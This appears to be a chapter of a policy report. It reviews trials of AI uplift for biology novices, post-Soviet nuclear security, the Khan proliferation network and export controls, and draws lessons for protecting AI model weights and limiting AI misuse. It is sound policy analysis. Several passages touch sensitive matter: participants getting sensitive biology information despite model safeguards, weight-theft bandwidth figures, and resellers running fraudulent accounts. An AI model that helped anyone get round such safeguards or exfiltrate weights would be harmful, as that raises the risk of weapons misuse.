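*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work through five tasks that together modelled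 making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded versus 55.3% of the others, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have done anything from lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

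So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

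Bad advice may explain part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

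Hands-on difficulty still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed despite having a workable plan. These 29 were probably also more skilled than average, so better advice might not raise everyone else's success rate to 41%. A better answer from a 2026 model also doesn't prove that a beginner would follow it correctly. But the trial's weak result should reassure people less than it did in February, especially since open-weight models have probably caught up with the closed models of mid-2025.

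AI helps beginners much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

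Developers have started running smaller trials before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to write a plan but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. Reflection concedes that the results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier.

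All these trials tested novices, which Aum's weapons makers were not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Endo, a virologist trying to work with bacteria, had such a gap. A laboratory trial with trained scientists working outside their specialty would give better evidence of how much AI could help a group like Aum than another trial with undergraduates.

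The trials also removed most of Aum's problems with organisation and secrecy. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials, and nobody had to hide. Forecasters seem to give these other obstacles a lot of weight. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

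Automation could eventually replace some of the practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build and stock the lab and repair equipment when it failed, and nobody has shown that the lab would let a novice do dangerous work.

### The four questions for a group like Aum

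When a dangerous capability requires physical inputs, suppliers can check their customers, as some companies now do by screening DNA orders. Aum needed chemicals, equipment and land, which weren't very scarce but had to come from somebody. A similar group with an AI model would still need materials and somewhere to work, but someone using AI to attack computer networks wouldn't need to buy these things.

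Aum's work left many traces that outsiders could see, but no agency put them together. Agencies also had other groups to look for. By 1999 the Deutch Commission had counted at least a dozen terrorist groups that had shown interest in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A group that consults a closed AI model also leaves its questions in the developer's logs. A group that runs an open-weight model privately avoids this, and may have less need to approach outside experts who might report it.

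Japanese police raided about 300 locations and arrested 398 members within six months of the attack. Aum members still managed to plant a cyanide device in a Tokyo station that May, and investigators could not account for all the chemicals. Once an AI model has spread, its copies would be even harder to recover.

Governments probably could not have bargained with Asahara, who expected the world to end, but they could have pressed Aum to cooperate by withholding the visas, tax breaks and legal recognition it wanted. Aum also depended on estate agents, wholesalers and manufacturers who had no wish to help terrorists. An AI model could replace some of the advice a group like this gets from outsiders, but not the goods it buys from them.

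## Securing weapons, materials and scientists after the Soviet collapse

Aum Shinrikyo had to make its own nerve agent, but American officials feared that another group might buy or steal a weapon from the former Soviet Union. When the country broke up in late 1991, it had more than 11,000 nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and thousands more elsewhere. One government had controlled the weapons, materials and experts with guards, closed cities and good pay, and all these controls weakened at once.

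Nobody knew exactly how much nuclear material there was, because Soviet facilities had not kept precise accounts. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister disclosed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much more than American analysts had thought. In a declassified cable from July 1994, the US embassy in Moscow warned that workers at two nuclear weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay, which made theft more likely (National Security Archive, 2014).

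### Paying for security at the source

In November 1991 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store and destroy their weapons. This assistance became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* traces its growth from an emergency measure into a set of programmes run by several departments.

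The United States first signed a general agreement with the host government. The agreement with Russia gave American contractors legal protection and let American officials check how the Russians used the equipment they received. The two governments then agreed on particular jobs, such as dismantling a submarine or protecting a warhead store. At nuclear sites, the work usually began with stronger doors, locks and fences. Alarms, electronic access controls and better accounting came later. The United States paid for most of this, but the host had to give the Americans access.

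The promise of help also made it easier for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to agree to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) published running totals, and the table combines figures from its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) with others from the Congressional Research Service.

| Work | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,616 by May 2013, against a 2018 target of 9,265 | DTRA |
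| Long-range missiles destroyed | 926 land-based and 695 submarine-launched | DTRA |
| Trainloads of warheads moved | 616 | DTRA |
| Chemical weapons agent destroyed | About 4,130 tonnes | DTRA |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded by the Energy Department | 39 naval sites and 25 on missile force bases | Congressional Research Service |
| Uranium and plutonium removed from civilian sites worldwide | 4,100 kg since May 2004 | Congressional Research Service |

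A "deactivated" warhead was no longer deployed, but Russia may have kept some in storage. Arms control treaties required many of the cuts, so Russia would probably have made some of them without American money. The programme's effect is clearest at the storage sites, which Russia could not afford to protect properly in the 1990s.

Congress provided about $2.4 billion for dismantling missiles, bombers and submarines, nearly three-quarters of it for Russia. The Energy Department received about $6.4 billion more between 1993 and 2014 to protect nuclear materials. One of the largest efforts, according to the National Security Archive, was a 1994 contract that cost American taxpayers nothing. Under it, Russia diluted uranium from dismantled warheads and sold it as fuel to American power plants for 20 years.

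### Project Sapphire

The programme's first major operation to secure nuclear material began with an offer from the material's owner. In 1993 the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan was almost bankrupt and had not paid its workers for months. Its warehouses held about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet submarine project that had ended in 1981. Moscow had apparently forgotten about the uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Kazakhstan was preparing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no use for it.

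*Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the sale came about. That September the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in the office of a hunting equipment company and told him about the uranium. In December Mette sent a note saying how much there was and that it was enriched to 90%. There was enough for about 20 bombs, and it had little protection.

The American government then paused for a month. It was busy with Ukraine and North Korea, and it had never removed a former enemy's bomb material from a third country. In February 1994 President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to let an American expert examine the uranium. Some officials in Washington wanted Russia to take it back, but Russia's leaders were not interested, so only two governments had to agree.

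A team of 31 Americans began repacking the uranium in October. The *Project Sapphire After Action Report* records about 2,200 kg of material in 1,032 containers, including lumps of metal, fuel rods and contaminated graphite. The team worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, and repacked it into 448 shipping containers. Bad weather and mechanical trouble held up the flights until 20 November, 14 months after Mette's first approach. Cargo planes then flew the uranium to Delaware, and trucks took it to a secure plant in Tennessee.

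The after-action report praised the team's technical work but criticised its security. Some members discussed classified details in their hotel and called home on unprotected lines. The team leader communicated so poorly with the agency supplying the interpreters that the agency learned the departure date only a week in advance.

The United States paid Kazakhstan in cash and in goods such as medical supplies and computers. Kassenova thinks trust between the two governments mattered most. Afterwards, Kazakh officials told the Americans about other dangers, including spent reactor fuel containing tonnes of plutonium and unprotected collections of rare disease samples.

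Inspectors had much more trouble removing enriched uranium from Iraq in 1993 than the Americans had removing it from Kazakhstan. Kelley recalls that environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste. The Americans avoided this objection by bringing the Kazakh uranium to the United States in secret.

### Paying the scientists

Buying uranium did not stop weapons scientists from taking their knowledge to another country. In 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar centre in Ukraine followed. Scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centres paid for the ones they approved. The Moscow centre awarded $836.5 million in grants to more than 70,000 former weapons scientists, an average of less than $12,000 each.

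The best evidence on whether this worked comes from a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Ball and Gerber (2005) reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state (the survey asked about Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea). According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, 12% of the scientists who had received Western grants said they would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

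That is encouraging, but the grants may not explain the whole difference. They were not assigned at random, and the scientists who won them may already have had better prospects at home. The 25% figure combines people who never applied with people whose applications failed, so it does not help separate the effect of the grants from that of existing prospects. The survey also measured what scientists said they might do, and Russia's nuclear ministry kept the survey researchers out of its institutes. The science centre programme itself paid for the survey.

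Scientists could also pass on their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreign specialists came to study at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

### How the scientist programmes drifted

Five American programmes all aimed to move weapons experts into permanent civilian jobs. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* explains how several of them gradually shifted from that goal to short research grants, which were easier to arrange and let managers tell Congress that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of scientists. The number of jobs never exceeded a few thousand, and most of the programmes never built a shared list of the experts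 of greatest concern.

Other problems were bureaucratic. The Pentagon gave conversion contracts to the lowest bidder, even when the company had no experience in Russia. Some Russian laboratories expected advanced projects but got plans for cheap consumer goods. The American national laboratories fought each other over money.

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 97 projects in the Energy Department's main programme for scientists. The projects had paid about 6,450 people. More than half of those people did not claim any weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so the programme may have strengthened the institutes it was supposed to draw people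 away from.

The Energy Department also claimed to have created 2,790 long-term jobs but had not checked the figure. It counted 350 jobs at one institute, where local officials could account for only 160 people, most of them part-time. The programme had no plan for ending its support, even after a senior Russian official told GAO that the programme was no longer relevant.

### Thefts, closed sites and the end of cooperation

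The *Annual Report to Congress on the Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities* (2006), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the known cases of stolen nuclear material. Thieves took 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium from a Russian nuclear institute in 1992 and about 3 kg in Moscow in 1994. By Kassenova's figures, a bomb needs roughly 30 kg, so neither theft was close to enough. Later seizures were smaller, such as about 18 grams in Georgia in 2010.

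Authorities recovered the material in every known case listed in 2006, but the list would not have included undetected thefts. Seizures had also become less common by then, which could mean that security had improved or that smugglers had become better at avoiding detection. ODNI's 2011 edition of the report concluded that undetected smuggling had occurred and that nobody knew the total. Russian officials sometimes gave conflicting accounts. One general claimed that his forces had twice stopped terrorists from scouting nuclear weapons stores, but his successor said the intruders had been picking mushrooms.

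Russia kept the Americans out of some of its most sensitive sites, including several military biological laboratories and plants that temporarily stored warheads. Disputes over access delayed work at warhead storage sites until an agreement in 2003. Russian officials complained that the Americans wanted to see Russian sites without opening their own. The American programmes made matters worse by sending separate requests to visit the same places, which looked to some Russians like spying.

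By 2012 Russia could pay for its own security and no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient. It let the general agreement expire in June 2013, and in late 2014 it refused further help protecting weapons-grade material. ODNI had already questioned whether Russia would maintain the expensive American equipment. The wider programme continues elsewhere and now works with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

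### What a government could pay for in AI

The closest AI counterpart to guarding a uranium store is protecting the weights of an unreleased model from theft. A large model's size makes it harder to steal. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, far more than the text the model sends to its users. If a developer limits the traffic leaving the computers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying them out through that connection would take about three months. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It designed its new protections mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, so they may not stop the most capable government hackers.

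Governments responded in 2025 with advice and rules more than with money. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on security agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased model weights. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets security goals and lets smaller developers ask the EU's AI Office for support.

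Unlike the Ulba plant, frontier developers can afford good security, so the case for public money is stronger for smaller developers with dangerous models. The case is also fairly strong for defences against foreign governments, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. As in Russia, a government that paid for equipment would need the right to check that the developer used it and kept it working.

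Buying a model would accomplish much less than the United States' purchase of Kazakhstan's uranium did, because the seller could keep a copy. Kazakhstan was also glad to be rid of its uranium, whereas a company such as Z.ai publishes weights because it wants people to use them. A government might pay a developer to delay publication for more testing, but a Chinese company would probably be as reluctant as Russia was to let American officials inspect its sites.

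Paying experts to stay would also work differently for AI, because leading researchers are already well paid. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million to leave its competitors. Such offers keep a few people in well-paid work, but those who accept them take know-how from one company to another. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Travel limits may keep some knowledge in the country, but they do not stop researchers from publishing it.

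A bankrupt AI developer would resemble the unpaid Soviet laboratories. Its security staff might leave while its creditors looked for someone to buy its model weights. A government could prepare by setting aside emergency money to protect the weights and keep the few employees who know where all the copies are. It would need to know in advance which companies and employees mattered. Most American programmes for Soviet scientists never worked out which scientists mattered.

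All of these measures have to come before release, as the four questions show.

| Question | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Does the capability need a scarce physical input? | Training needs scarce chips, but a thief needs only the files | Users need enough computing power to run the model, which may be a laptop |
| Does the work leave traces an outsider can see? | Auditors can check a known developer's security, though a stolen copy leaves nothing missing | Private use leaves few traces |
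| Can it be taken back once spread? | The developer can still lock up or delete every copy | Nobody can find and delete every copy |
| Can its holders be obliged or induced to cooperate? | The developer wants customers, investors and legal permission to operate | Anonymous users have little reason to cooperate |

Even perfect security would protect only one developer's copy of a model. Nobody could replace the uranium from Ulba without an enrichment plant, but another company can train a similar model and publish it. Project Sapphire took 14 months from the first offer to the last flight. AISI's July 2026 estimate implies that open-weight models can match a closed model's hacking ability in half that time or less.

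## The Khan network and the response to private suppliers

A government without a stockpile like the one at Ulba could try to buy the machines that enrich uranium. From the late 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and his associates sold these machines or their designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They worked through private firms on several continents, and many of these firms did not know what they were helping to build.

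### How the network worked

In the 1970s Khan worked for a company involved in a Dutch enrichment plant and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He then bought parts for Pakistan's own programme through middlemen, many of them European. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how he and his associates gradually began using this operation to sell as well as buy.

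A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. One machine achieves very little, so an enrichment plant connects thousands of them. Libya ordered 10,000, each with about 100 different components, or roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein write that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year.

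Libya was slow to become a customer. The IAEA found that Khan offered the country centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libyan officials thought the work too demanding for Libya. They got some drawings and components in 1991, their first complete centrifuges in 1997, and about two tonnes of uranium gas in 2000 and 2001. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

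Khan said he had acted without his government's knowledge, a claim many experts doubted. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, called the sales to Libya "almost exclusively private business transactions", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That judgement does not cover the earlier sales to Iran and North Korea.

### Why controls aimed at states missed it

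Most countries that made nuclear equipment belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which exports need a licence. Licensing officers checked what the item was and which country it was going to, so Khan's associates made sure that neither looked suspicious.

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described one case. In 2001 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, brought an order worth about $3.4 million to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian workshop with around 30 permanent staff. The workshop made parts for cars and the oil industry, and the staff thought this order was for the latter. The workshop bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, in grades not subject to export controls, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. He took back each drawing once the part was finished and erased the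 files from the computers, telling the staff that he was protecting trade secrets.

The workshop sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear experts, who could not say whether the parts belonged to a centrifuge. Malaysian law did not control such parts anyway. The police had an obvious interest in clearing a Malaysian company, but Albright and Hinderstein also thought its owners seemed unaware of what was going on.

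Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Turkey and South Africa, where workshops made other parts, were both members. Albright and Hinderstein point out that membership even helped the network, because companies in those two countries could import from other members with almost no checks on how they used the goods. Most of the equipment then went to Dubai's free trade zone, where the network repackaged it for Libya. Each government along the way saw a fairly ordinary sale to a country that was allowed to buy.

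### The seizure and Libya's decision

American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network by 2000. According to Frontline/World, an American television programme, the CIA got inside the Malaysian workshop's operation and followed a shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery". The network then loaded it onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. In early October 2003, with German and Italian consent, the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts.

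Even this operation missed centrifuge parts from Turkey, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya. Tahir told the Malaysian police that he had sent another consignment of Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later, and that it also arrived.

Libya had started negotiating before the seizure. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, recounts that Muammar Qadhafi's son and his intelligence chief approached the British in March 2003, wanting to "clear the air" about the country's weapons. For months Libya refused to let anyone verify what it had. After the British told the Libyans about the seizure, they agreed to a visit by American and British experts, and on 19 December Libya publicly gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Qadhafi also wanted foreign investment and an end to sanctions, so the seizure probably made him disclose more,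 and sooner, rather than prompting him to negotiate.

### What the agencies got right and wrong

Inspectors could now compare what Libya had with what American analysts had expected. The WMD Commission, which had harshly criticized the Iraq estimates, judged the intelligence work on Libya mostly a success.

| Subject | Estimate before December 2003 | What Libya declared or inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
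| Nuclear equipment | Centrifuge equipment and uranium gas | Largely as estimated |
| First nuclear warhead | Possible as early as 2007 | Unrealistic |
| Mustard agent | At most about 100 tonnes | About 24 tonnes |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500, all empty |
| Biological weapons | At least a small research programme | No evidence, but the question stayed open |
| Missiles | A weak domestic programme and work on longer-range Scuds | Generally as estimated |

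The analysts' worst error was their estimate of how soon Libya could have a bomb. In 1999 they put the earliest date at 2015, and two years later they changed it to 2007 because they had learned how much Libya was buying. The WMD Commission faulted them for treating purchases as working equipment. The agencies had collected far more information about what Libya bought than about what its engineers could do with it.

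A list of centrifuge purchases can be misleading. The rotor, the part that spins, is one of the hardest parts to make. A South African company tried to make rotors for Libya and failed, and the IAEA found that Libya never received the rotating parts for the 10,000 machines. Libya could have received most of the million parts and still been unable to enrich any uranium. The analysts also wrote only about when Libya "could" have a warhead, not how likely that was.

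The WMD Commission praised analysts for changing their minds when new information arrived. Before 1999 they had regarded Libya as incompetent, and in 2003 some suggested that Qadhafi might give up his weapons.

### How long they waited

The agencies watched the network for about three years before seizing the shipment. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later argued that acting early would have removed only the visible part of the network and let the rest rebuild. Tobey adds that the CIA tried to watch Khan so closely that he could do little harm. But Libya received its uranium gas and the weapon documents during those years, so the surveillance did not stop the most dangerous deliveries.

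Tenet's concern was still reasonable. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that some members of the network destroyed evidence once they learned of the seizure. Tinner left the Malaysian workshop that same month and reportedly took his computer's hard disk with him.

The delay in the 1990s is harder to defend. Western agencies suspected early in the decade that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges, and by mid-decade inspectors had discovered that Khan had offered Iraq a weapon design. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that the United States too often put other priorities ahead of stopping him.

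In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and was pardoned and placed under house arrest. Prosecutors elsewhere had mixed results. Dawn reported that the British authorities dropped their case against one alleged middleman, who denied any involvement, after an inquiry covering a dozen countries.

It is also unclear how much Khan's customers gained. Daniel Salisbury, in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), notes that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates, and that some goods were so poor Khan had to replace them. Salisbury finds no comparable network in the following twenty years. This may mean governments had learned to stop such sellers, but Iran and North Korea had also learned to buy parts for themselves.

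The designs may outlast the network. The IAEA reported that its members had kept much of their sensitive information, including material on weapon design, in electronic form. Even after shipping Libya's centrifuges to the United States, inspectors could not know how many copies of the files remained.

### A coalition without a treaty

The United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Governments that join endorse a statement of principles and agree to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget. Members use powers they already have, such as searching ships that are in their ports or fly their flag. They also practise together, including in an exercise at sea that Japan hosted in December 2025.

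The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 countries. They include Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, where the network had done much of its work, but not South Africa, Pakistan, India, China or Russia. A voluntary coalition can grow quickly because nobody has to negotiate a treaty that everyone will ratify, but the countries it most needs can stay out.

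Evidence that the initiative works is limited. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who negotiated with Libya, told Tobey that it was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". But the initiative was only four months old, and the operation needed the consent of just two friendly governments, which might have agreed anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists two later successes, both involving missile technology. In 2007 four members stopped a shipment to Syria, and in 2011 the US Navy made a ship turn back to North Korea. Officials keep some successes secret to protect investigations, and undetected shipments can't be counted.

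### A duty on every state

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member state to make it a crime for private groups and individuals to acquire or trade in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also protect dangerous materials and control exports, including goods that only pass through their ports. These duties addressed the gap that Tahir had used in Malaysia, where the parts were legal to make and sell. Some developing countries objected that such obligations should come from a treaty they had helped to negotiate.

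Governments are supposed to report to the Security Council's 1540 Committee on what they have done. According to the committee, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report by March 2023, but a report shows only that a government has described its laws. The committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* set no required format, which makes the reports hard to compare.

Other measures look less impressive. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that 157 countries have named an official contact. Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, had passed export control laws by March 2026, almost 22 years after the resolution. Malaysia passed its law in 2010. In 2025 the committee's members could not agree on a work programme after six revisions, and in 2026 the committee still had vacancies among its experts.

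Some of the delay comes from the amount of work involved. Costa Rica's April 2026 workshop to develop its national plan involved more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions.

### Middlemen in AI supply

Chip smugglers are the closest match to Khan's middlemen. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that others in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, much as someone in Dubai had relabelled the centrifuge parts. Earlier that year Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

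Resellers of model access hide the buyer rather than the goods. In February 2025, Microsoft described a network that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services. Some members built the tools, others sold the access, and their customers used it to make sexual images of celebrities and other banned content. In a 2026 complaint about distillation, Anthropic described a similar reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A developer can close these accounts within minutes, faster than any government could shut down a workshop abroad, but the reseller can open more.

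Sites that host open-weight models are more like the port of Dubai than Khan's associates, because they work openly and nearly all their users have lawful purposes. They can still act as a chokepoint. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. By July users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media. When rules apply to only one host, users move the files elsewhere, just as strict controls in Germany had led Khan to place orders in countries with weaker ones.

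That is the best argument for duties on every state. A narrow version might oblige governments to outlaw trade in stolen model weights and stolen accounts, and to require sellers of advanced chips to record who their customers are. A broader version would face a disagreement that Resolution 1540 avoided, because governments broadly agreed that terrorists should not have nuclear weapons but do not agree that companies should stop publishing capable models. Even the narrow version would probably take years to reach national law, much longer than the capability lag.

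A coalition of the countries where chip distributors, cloud companies and payment firms are based could start sooner, by sharing the names of front companies and closing accounts together. Without China, it could do little about the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. It could also do little to stop a transfer once it had started. The BBC China took days to sail from Dubai to the Mediterranean, but a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second.

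Investigators would face Tenet's choice between watching and acting. Watching a chip smuggler for a few months might reveal the buyers, and officials could still seize the next shipment. But if someone is selling stolen weights, each day of watching may allow another permanent copy to be made.

The answers to the four questions therefore depend on the type of middleman. Chip smugglers deal in a scarce physical input and leave shipping and payment records, and customs officers can seize their goods. Resellers need no scarce goods of their own, but they leave traces in the developer's logs. The developer can cut off their access but cannot take back what their customers have already learned or copied. Hosts can see who uploads a file and can delete their own copy, but they cannot delete copies that others have downloaded.

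Criminal middlemen will cooperate only under threat of prosecution. Hosts, cloud companies and payment firms have reputations and licences to protect, and many would rather not help an attacker. But they would need to know what to look for. The staff at the Malaysian workshop saw a consultant erase his drawings but had no reason to suspect that the work involved centrifuges.

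## Export controls on computers, encryption and AI models

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information to foreign buyers. Khan's buyers got around these controls by hiding what their orders were for. Controls on computers and encryption software had a different problem in the same years, because ordinary products improved until anyone could buy what officials had been trying to restrict. American officials loosened the controls on computing over much of the 1990s. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off access to two AI models.

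### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept shared lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and companies sometimes cheated. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. But the members shared an opponent and made most of the world's advanced equipment, so a refusal was usually hard to get around.

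CoCom closed in March 1994. Russia had become a possible customer, and the members no longer agreed on whom to refuse. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. The members still agree on a common list of controlled goods, but each government decides on its own licences and none can veto another's sale. China has never joined. If the United States refused a licence to export a computer, a company in another member country could sell a similar one.

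### Limits on computer speed

The United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For each processor, officials took the number of operations it could perform and adjusted it for word length, the size of the numbers it handled at once:

rating = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length in bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit processor got full credit and a 32-bit processor got two-thirds. When identical processors shared a memory, each one after the first counted for three-quarters. Four 64-bit processors that could each perform a billion operations per second therefore rated 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS. Licensing officers could calculate the rating from the manufacturer's specifications without testing the computer.

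In the early 1990s a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the US government raised the threshold to 1,500. From October 1995 it sorted countries into four groups with different limits. The table shows the limits above which exporters needed a licence for the group that included China, Russia and India. It draws on White House announcements and GAO reports.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
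|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months, as officials tried to keep up with mass-market computers. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple advertised it as a machine that the US government classed as a weapon. A Chinese buyer could get ordinary processors from many dealers, so requiring a licence for the finished machine cost American companies sales without delaying the buyer much.

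Officials also rated machines one at a time, a second weakness that raising the limit did not fix. In 1994 engineers working for NASA built a fast computer by linking 16 ordinary processors with standard network cables. A program on such a cluster divides a problem into pieces, gives one to each machine and combines the results. This works well when the pieces are mostly independent, as in trying millions of possible passwords. It works less well for some simulations of explosions, where each machine must repeatedly wait for its neighbours' results.

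Suppose a military laboratory had bought 100 computers in 1998, each rated at 1,900 MTOPS, just below the limit. Their combined rating would have been 190,000 MTOPS. Even if the machines wasted half of that waiting for messages from one another, the laboratory would still have had nearly 50 times the power the government would let it buy in a single machine. In December 2000 GAO concluded that the system was ineffective, largely because it could not stop countries from linking machines. Two years later GAO criticised the increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, because officials had not properly analysed what the faster computers would let foreign militaries do.

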